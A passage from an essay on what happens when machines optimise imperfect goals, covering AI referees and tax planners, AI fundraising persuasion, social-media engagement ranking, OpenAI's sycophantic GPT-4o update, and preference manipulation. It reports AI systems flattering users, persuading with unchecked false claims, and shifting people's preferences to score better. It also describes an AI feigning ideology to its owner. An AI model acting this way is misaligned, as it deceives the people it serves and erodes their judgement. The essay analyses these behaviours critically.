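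The value chosen here is majority rule. A payout scheme that gives three players 5 coins each and the fourth 1 coin would probably win a vote against one that gives all four players 4 coins each, although both hand out 16 in total. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a majority could gain at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the program's goal.

The rich player had some protection because the others needed his coins. Koster and colleagues trained another program on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, it gave nearly everything to the three poorer players, who made up three quarters of the voters. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the original program. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not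 have this protection.

### A different tax for each definition of welfare

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated an economy in which AI agents gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay tax for ten years, while an AI planner sets the tax rates. The researchers chose the planner's goal themselves and tried two versions. The first was to maximise the agents' average well-being, giving more weight to those with low incomes. The second was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

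The study compared the planner with human ideas rather than human participants: no tax, a simplified American income tax, and a formula by the economist Saez that is optimal in simpler economies. In a world with four agents, the planner scored 8% higher than Saez's tax on well-being and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, these margins fell to 2% and 8.6%.

The ranking of the taxes designed by people depended on the definition of welfare. Saez's tax always beat the American one on well-being but often lost to it on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the planner also set lower taxes overall when it maximised equality times productivity. The tax that such a planner recommended to a government would therefore depend on the definition of welfare it was given.

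A hypothetical change to the formula shows how much the result can depend on it. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same project, reports that the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax. Multiplying equality by productivity gives a score about 31% higher than with no tax. Someone who also wants a balance between the two, but cares less about equality, might multiply productivity by the fourth root of equality instead, and the planner's economy would then score about 2% lower than one with no tax.

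Simulated high earners also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, which moved more of their income into low tax brackets. The planner still produced the best scores because it had trained against agents who did this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results depend on the choice of welfare function and on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers can also move abroad or vote the government out. Zheng and colleagues say that their tax policies are not ready for use.

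### Raising money for charity

The most recent of these comparisons is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which measured donations to the charity Save the Children. It recruited 2,888 people online for typed conversations that typically lasted about ten minutes. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, others with one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, they chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

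The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour, and the best could win up to £1,000 more. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3p more. The 14.7p difference has a margin of error of about 3.4p, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

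The typed format favoured the machine because the experimenters disabled copying and pasting, and canvassers could not write while they waited for a reply. The £1 limit was also far below the average of about £36 that AppcoUK's real donors had given. The canvassers might do better in person, where donors can see them, or when asking for larger gifts.

In related experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much message speed and length matter. AI models changed people's views more than elite debaters did, including world champions, even after the debaters had hours of coaching. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers note that previous AI debaters could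 not match professional ones.

Much of the models' advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims. They made about 37 per conversation with no limits on speed or length, compared with about 12 when held to human limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A machine that maximises persuasion therefore gains little from checking its facts. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. These results come from the experiments on opinions, so the accuracy of Claude's appeals for the charity may have been higher or lower.

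The sum raised leaves out other goods besides truth. The experimenters did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and some donors might have minded. A donor might also regret the gift, or give less to another charity because of it. If every charity used such a system, some of their gains would come at one another's expense. The sum also excludes the cost of raising the money, and including it would probably favour the machine.

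Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and gave no sign of feeling bullied. They also reported that it used more "commitment escalation", which means getting people to agree to something small before asking for more. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who had just been persuaded may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

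About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. People who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This hardly matters to a charity that wants a single gift, because it keeps the money from the first round. But many charities depend on people who give for years, and the first result would have been a poor guide to later giving.

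### From short tasks to open-ended goods

The experiments on opinions show the same problem on a larger scale. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The short test correctly identified the models as the better persuaders, but using it to estimate lasting changes of mind would have overstated their effect almost sevenfold.

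The machines in these studies also had very few ways to act. The bail program could only rank defendants, and the researchers fixed how many it could jail. The referee could only divide a pot of coins, so it could not threaten voters or change what they wanted. These machines resemble the cautious machine in the earlier table, which improves what is in its goal and leaves the rest alone. Their success is good evidence that such machines can beat people even with an imperfect goal. It is much weaker evidence about a machine free to pursue happiness or justice by any means it can find.

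Researchers also choose tasks with results they can count. Machines could therefore win many of these contests and still fail to promote goods that are much harder to count, such as good friendships or a trusted court system.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured how much the choice of goal mattered by changing only the goal and keeping the data and method the same. Researchers could do the same with fundraising by telling one copy of a model to raise as much money as possible and another to help people give in a way they would still endorse a year later. Counting false claims, regrets and gifts to other charities would teach them more about open-ended goods than another experiment in which a model raises more than human canvassers.

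## Deployed products: systems tuned to approval and engagement

In January 2018, Facebook gave its News Feed ranking software the goal of increasing meaningful contact between friends and family, which hardly anyone would object to. Twitter has ranked posts by how likely each user is to respond to them, and in April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on its users' thumbs-up ratings. Each system did well on measures its makers had chosen, but users disliked part of the result.

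### Meaningful interactions on Facebook

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. It would also rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and businesses.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked documents, describes Facebook's attempt to make its platform healthier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site. Less publicly, the company was also motivated by a fear that people would eventually leave, as comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017.

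Facebook measured success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. But a furious comment could score as many points as a kind one. The publisher BuzzFeed's popular post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments counted as significant, together they scored the same as 480,000 likes.

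According to Facebook's own tests in August 2018, the change mostly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

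Publishers and politicians had meanwhile noticed that Facebook's new ranking rewarded comments, and thousands of people learned how to provoke others into commenting. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but that "you use what works". This is adversarial Goodhart, and people did much of the optimising.

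### The price of an angry face

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* article based on the same leak, describes how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook counted every reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, reasoning that reactions showed a stronger emotional response than likes. Zuckerberg once told a user that people could click the angry face to show that they disliked something, but the software treated that click as a signal to show them more posts like it.

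In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, abuse and low-quality news. Facebook lowered their value in stages:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes |
| 2020 | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 |

The Cato Institute, an American think tank, objects that every emoji got the same boost and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts. The leaked figures of 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones a week support that ratio. But the totals don't show which posts benefited. If 260 love reactions were spread evenly across 130 family photos and 10 angry ones all went to a single false story, then at five points per reaction each photo would gain 10 points and the story would gain 50.

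After Facebook set the value of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before. If that is right, rewarding anger for three years had not made users more active. However, in the same revision Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to the value of two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to game the system. Some of the improvement could have come from those changes.

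Safeguards added on top of the score sometimes failed. The software could halve a post's score if it judged the post harmful. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Those posts would still be at the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

### What Facebook changed and what it disputes

Facebook's staff also proposed broader changes to the ranking formula. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people would keep commenting on it or sharing it as it spread from user to user. Tests on civic and health posts showed that reducing this boost also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social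 interactions as Facebook measured them. A fall in the proxy had thus become a reason to reject a change meant to serve the original aim. In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

The company disputes the conclusions journalists drew from the leak. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions in America had grown for decades before Facebook existed. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, argued in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that reporters had picked quotations selectively and that some proposed fixes do more harm than good. His point about selective quotation is fair as a general warning about leaks, since the staff most worried about a problem probably write the most memos about it. But Clegg did not discuss the 2018 change, and neither he nor Stone explained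 why users thought their feeds had got worse.

Outside researchers have struggled to settle the matter. The Outline, an online magazine, looked at 20 publishers and found that those producing clickbait, deliberately polarising material or fake news had lost interactions by April 2018. This suggests that the new formula didn't favour these publishers from the start. It doesn't contradict the later memos, because publishers and parties needed time to learn what worked.

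*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that engagement with news declined until the end of 2017, rose until early 2020 and then dropped again. Both turning points coincide with changes to the ranking, but the study could not separate the ranking from other causes, and the second also coincided with the start of the pandemic. The gap between what conservatives and liberals clicked on narrowed for much of the period, but widened sharply around the second change, when Facebook was reducing the weight of shares. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that the 2018 formula drove people apart.

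Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* is the most ambitious attempt to isolate a cause. Shaw used American data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how far the update increased homophily, the extent to which people are connected with others who share their views. For every 1% increase in homophily, the lead of unreliable articles over reliable ones in engagement grew by 0.41%, and people's tendency to favour news that suited their politics grew by 0.46%. Shaw thinks people share such news more readily when they expect approval from those who see it, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

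The method assumes that the update affected news only by changing whose posts people saw. But the update also changed the rewards for comments and reactions and reduced the number of posts from publishers, so some of the effect may have little to do with homophily.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A platform can defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Behaviour is sometimes the better guide, since people may say they want serious journalism because it sounds respectable. But people may also look at something without wanting more of it, as when drivers slow down to see a car crash.

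Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The second list is a reasonable human baseline because it reflects only people's own choices of whom to follow. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

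The table gives the difference that Twitter's ranking made, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied for the chronological list.

| Measure | Ranked list compared with chronological list |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
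| Reader's happiness after a tweet | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Internal experiments at Twitter had already found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Users also said they liked the tweets it chose very slightly more overall than those in an unranked feed. For political tweets, however, the algorithm did worse than no ranking. It chose angrier tweets that left readers thinking less of the other political side, and readers said they didn't want them.

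Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and there were fewer tweets from the other side. The new feed did not significantly change how users felt about either side.

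So when people could choose deliberately, they asked for a calmer feed that contradicted them less. Other research found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference showed people more from outside their own race or religion, so the bias towards one's own group may be more deliberate in politics than elsewhere. Milli and colleagues partly repaired the feed by ranking tweets that didn't attack political opponents above those that did when a user wanted both equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

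The third feed was only simulated, using about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen. Users might welcome polite tweets from their opponents if a platform searched all its tweets to find them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

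The model had been trained on several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. With these scores fixed, the flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total.

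OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the training. A test like that can hardly reveal that users approve of bad answers. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness.

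OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the figures and released it, which it now calls the wrong decision. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an early phase in which volunteers would try new models. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

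This version of GPT-4o was in full use for only a few days, so the episode is weak evidence of how much newer models flatter people. A tester could measure that by asking a model the same question while posing as several users with opposing opinions, then checking whether the facts in its answers change. Canale's comparison of model sizes was inconclusive on sycophancy, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

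### Why controlled evidence is scarce

OpenAI also changed the model's use of memory and recent data in the same update, and it believes that changes which looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the flattery. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. Facebook could have randomly assigned users to different formulas, and the leaked memos mention many such tests, but the public has seen only fragments of the results and not the data. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes a researcher who says that without access to the algorithm, nobody outside the company can tell what caused the shift his team found.

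The timing of a ranking change is weak evidence of its effects. One security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it counted from the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angry on any platform. The evidence is somewhat better when a company changes the ranking repeatedly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that average reactions to news dropped by about a third around the time Facebook finished reducing the prominence of news for all users, and by well over a third around a later round of restrictions. But the second drop also coincided with Facebook's ban on news in Canada.

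Researchers have run a few large randomised experiments on feeds, with mixed results. In autumn 2020, a team working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, switched off the ranking for some users of both platforms and found no significant effect on political polarisation. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, warns in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, that the result applies only to the algorithms of that autumn. People who found the unranked feed dull may also have gone elsewhere for equally divisive material.

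*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week trial run in 2023. Moving people from a chronological feed to X's ranking made them more active and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, but the trial detected no change in party identification. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that 4,965 people took part and that the effects lasted after users went back to a chronological feed. This may help to explain the result from Meta, because switching off a ranking after years of use might not undo its earlier effects.

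Other experimenters have changed what the ranking rewards. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 American election. It reports that the alternative feeds reduced polarisation with little change in use. People given these feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported more bad experiences, and their well-being did not change.

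All these experiments could miss the effect that worried the Polish parties. If a ranking leads politicians to write nastier posts, people in the control group see nastier posts too, so comparing the groups won't reveal the change. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the ranking across whole countries or platforms, which only the companies could do.

### Approval, engagement and considered judgement

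Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to spend his savings on opening a restaurant, and it calls the plan brilliant. He clicks thumbs-up straight away. Over the next month he comes back twenty times to talk about menus, which a company would count as strong engagement. A year later, his savings are gone and he wishes the chatbot had asked him about the rent. His approval, his use of the product and his considered judgement are all evidence of what he wants, but a chatbot trained only on the first two would give the same advice to the next customer.

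Considered judgement comes closest to what people endorse on reflection, but it is slow to arrive and companies rarely collect it. Clicks are plentiful and immediate, so they dominate training even when the designers would prefer a better signal. These signals don't always conflict. Twitter's ranking increased engagement and also slightly increased stated satisfaction, except on political topics.

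Asking people later also becomes less reliable as the machine gains influence over them. OpenAI wanted to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a person who has spent a year with a flattering adviser may be very satisfied, partly because nobody has told him what he got wrong. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to identify users who would reward bad advice, and waiting longer for their feedback would help only if they had come to regret the advice. A designer who relies on people's considered judgement therefore has to make sure that the machine hasn't shaped it, for instance by asking people who have also heard from someone with no stake in pleasing them.

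## History, surveys and psychology: endorsed goals that do harm or have no settled meaning

Considered judgement can also be badly wrong. Aristotle thought hard about slavery and defended it, and for most of recorded history educated people approved of practices that hardly anyone would defend today. A machine that pursued their goals would have made their societies worse.

### Goals that people accepted for centuries

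Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived through a moral catastrophe, in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and fixed social ranks. They attribute these practices to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and say that even the victims often didn't find them obviously wrong.

This fits inherited rank better than it fits slavery. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, so many of them evidently didn't endorse the system, and their owners had a financial interest in it as well as moral beliefs about it. When we say a society endorsed slavery, we mostly mean that the people with power did. A machine that sought approval for its goals in such a society would probably have asked the owners.

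Suppose that 100 enslaved people escape from a region's plantations each year and patrols recapture 20 of them. A machine with the goal of enforcing the law recaptures 90. The escapees' best protection was that the patrols were lazy, incompetent or secretly sympathetic, and the machine removes it. The human patrols produce a better outcome because they are worse at reaching the goal.

Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is happening now, though they differ on what it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that opponents of abortion see over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides. People who think that distant strangers matter as much as compatriots point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Socialists point to extreme inequality, and some conservatives point to falling marriage rates. People can hold any of these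 views without thinking that the world is worse than extinction, or even that it is getting worse.

A machine that pursued whatever most people approve of today would therefore commit a serious wrong according to at least some of these views. We can't learn from history which of them is right, but history does make it unlikely that our generation is the first not to approve of anything terrible.

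### Farmed animals

Our treatment of farmed animals may be one example. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions of them live in misery every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human lives over recent centuries.

Whether it does depends on how much an animal's suffering counts. Suppose that 40 billion animals suffer and 8 billion people are better off than their ancestors, or five animals for every person. Let w be the weight of one animal's suffering compared with one person's gain. The total suffering equals the total gain when 5w = 1, or w = 0.2. Someone who thinks that chickens feel very little might set w at 0.01, and the suffering would then cancel only 5% of the gain. If w were 0.5, the suffering would be two and a half times the gain.

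Defenders of animal farming also argue that meat is nourishing, that billions of people enjoy it and that many farmers live by selling it. Most farmed animals would never have existed if nobody ate them, so farming could also be good for an animal if its life is pleasant overall. This is a reasonable defence of keeping cows on good pasture, but it doesn't do much to justify keeping a hen in a cage all its life. People can accept farming and still object to many of its practices, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's complaint is about lives of misery.

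A machine told to supply plenty of cheap meat would have a goal that people support every day by buying it. A more capable machine would probably keep more animals in less space. But many shoppers who buy the cheapest chicken also say they oppose cruelty to animals, so they might reject this result if they thought about it. Designers can't wait for later generations to settle the matter, because leaving animals out of the goal already sets w to zero.

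### Fanatical ideologies

Some people sincerely endorse goals that nearly everyone else finds horrifying. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and co-authors, describes fanatics as people who are certain that some book, leader or party is infallible, see the world as a struggle between their own good side and an evil one, and will use any means to win. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies and opposed violence.

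Althaus and co-authors count fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and they attribute about 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. They admit that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are uncertain. Starting in 1800 also affects the count, because it excludes most of the Atlantic slave trade, which killed over 15 million people and which traders ran largely for profit.

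One reader of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that unequal power explains more than belief does, and gave the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as examples. Another comment warns that mainstream worldviews can be just as dangerous when their followers are confident of their own benevolence. It mentions the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged. Both objections seem fair, and both give reason to worry about powerful machines, because whoever owns one has an enormous advantage over everybody else and may be entirely confident of meaning well.

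Fanaticism has often made people less capable. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists and rejected parts of physics as "Jewish", which contributed to the failure of its nuclear programme. The Islamic State used resources to hold an unimportant town because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Althaus and co-authors suggest that a fanatic's AI might profess the ideology to its owner while secretly reasoning from evidence. It could then serve the ideology without making the mistakes that have weakened such movements.

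They roughly estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. The estimate comes mainly from surveys that ask whether violence for a cause can be justified, and it depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic. People may also say yes without ever meaning to act on it.

Althaus and co-authors also ran their own survey of 3,082 adults in six countries on extreme and eternal punishment. They counted participants as a concern only if they wanted a hell to be created, chose "forever" on a separate question, and chose at least 1% on another. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of participants met this test, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

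These figures are shocking but weak evidence. They cover only the 1,084 participants, about 35% of the total, who met the researchers' criteria. The participants came from online panels, where some people click through questions quickly to earn more, and many contradicted themselves. Translation may have changed what the questions meant. Althaus and co-authors add that no serious theologian they know of has proposed that humans should build a hell, and that most believers would think the idea blasphemous.

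One popular way of handling disagreement, giving every group a share of the future to use as it likes, needs limits on what people may do with their share, and somebody has to choose those limits. Without them, the approach works well for people who want cathedrals or forests. But if even 1% of people used their share to torture their enemies, the total suffering could be enormous, and a better optimiser would make it worse.

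### When people don't know what they want

Most people's goals are much less alarming, but they can be surprisingly hard to identify. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked which was more attractive. They then laid the photographs face down, handed over the chosen one and asked the men to explain their choice. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One man praised the woman's smile, although the woman he had picked looked solemn.

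A second finding comes from patients whose brain hemispheres can't communicate normally. Researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When they asked him why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the word, so he had apparently made up a motive and believed it.

People also choose inconsistently when only the wording changes. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. If the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Whether a machine that learned from people's answers chose the certain option or the gamble would therefore depend on which wording they were given.

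Some of this research has held up better than the rest. Psychologists have found the photograph effect with other kinds of choices, and the wording effect has survived large replications. They have had much less success repeating other experiments that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, in which smells or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgements. Even the findings that have held up have limits, because a man who can't say why he liked a stranger's face may still know that he loves his children.

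Muehlhauser and Helm hope that brain research will help. The brain seems to have one system that weighs consequences and another that repeats whatever worked before, as when a smoker who is trying to quit reaches for a cigarette out of habit. If the first system's values are consistent, researchers might one day read them directly and ignore the habits. This was speculation in 2012, and it assumes that we would always side with the deliberate system. Someone who visits a sick friend on impulse, after calculating that the trip isn't worth it, may prefer the impulse to the calculation.

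Even careful deliberation may not produce the numbers that a formula needs. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, asks how someone would score a product on 24 criteria such as price, safety and elegance. Nobody can say exactly how elegant a kettle is, or whether its safety matters three times as much as its elegance or one and a half times as much. People choose a kettle anyway, but their choice doesn't reveal precise weights they already had.

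### Three voters and no winner

People who know exactly what they want can still disagree in a way that leaves no clear group preference. Suppose a town of three residents asks a machine to spend a grant on whichever of three projects most of them prefer.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Park | Clinic | School |
| Ben | Clinic | School | Park |
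| Chloe | School | Park | Clinic |

Anna and Chloe prefer the park to the clinic, and Anna and Ben prefer the clinic to the school. Yet Ben and Chloe prefer the school to the park, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. Whatever the machine builds, two of the three residents would rather have something else.

The town could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project. If the park faces the clinic first, the park wins and then loses to the school. If the clinic faces the school first, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. If the school faces the park first, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. The project left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

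A natural remedy is to ask how strongly people feel. Suppose they give each project a score from 0 to 10:

| | Park | Clinic | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 12 |

The clinic now wins easily. But Chloe likes the clinic least, and if she raises her score for the park to 10 and lowers her score for the clinic to 0, the park wins by 20 to 19. The method also assumes that a 9 from Anna means the same as a 9 from Ben, which nobody can check.

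If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle like this occurs in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. But cycles arise constantly on some subjects, such as how to divide a sum of money, where any division can lose a majority vote to another that takes one person's share and spreads it among the rest. So although the referee that Koster and colleagues trained beat the rules they tested it against, another rule could always have beaten it.

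### A machine that changes its judges

In the cases so far, people's preferences stayed the same while the machine consulted them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what happens when preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't follow both her earlier instruction and her present one.

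If the assistant's goal is to satisfy Alice in the future, it has a third option, which is to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly. She ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who first gave the instructions would have been horrified.

Another example shows why such a plan can score well. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him another. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so from the third step on, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

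Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If a changed person would be more satisfied on average than the machine could ever make the original one, changing them is the best plan over a long enough period. For example, a user might rate a service at 6 points a day, but at 7 if the machine first made him less demanding, which would mean losing 50 points once. The change would lower the total by 20 points over 30 days but raise it by 50 over 100 days.

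Letting only the original person judge doesn't solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, it would keep him that way, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. In an example from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his original ambition encourages him to write and then keeps him writing, however unhappy he becomes.

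The table lists the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare and the main weakness of each.

| What the machine tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as they are then | It may make people easier to please |
| The person at the end, looking back | It may do anything they will later approve of |
| The person at the start | It may lock in old wishes or make the later person miserable |
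| The person as they would have become without it | It can't help them to become wiser than that |
| The person at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may have almost nothing it can do |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every possible version, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

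RLHF resembles the second row, because people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The last row is the most cautious. In Bob's case, the person he is now and the person he might become want opposite things, so the machine can only leave him alone.

The numbers in Bob's case would also fit a man who hates exercise until a coach talks him into running, and who then loves it. Most of us would go by that man's later wishes, even if we were inclined to go by Bob's original ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate, so a designer has to bring in a view about what is good for people.

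### What people would want on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this kind. One of their examples is Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. A machine that extrapolated her values could act on that wish instead of her desire for cake.

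The proposal has an advantage when goals are harmful in themselves. If a slaveholder defends slavery only because he believes false things about the people he owns, a machine that worked out what he would want with better information would not help him keep slaves. The proposal could also resolve some contradictions, since people often change their preferences when they notice a conflict between them. And it would leave room for moral progress, whereas a machine built in 1700 to serve the values of that time might have preserved them permanently.

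Muehlhauser and Helm list several open questions: whose values the machine should extrapolate, by what method, how far different people's values would converge, and whether the machine could extrapolate them without doing unacceptable harm. Bostrom points out that if only humans count, the result may be ungenerous to animals. The designers would have to decide who counts before the machine began extrapolating.

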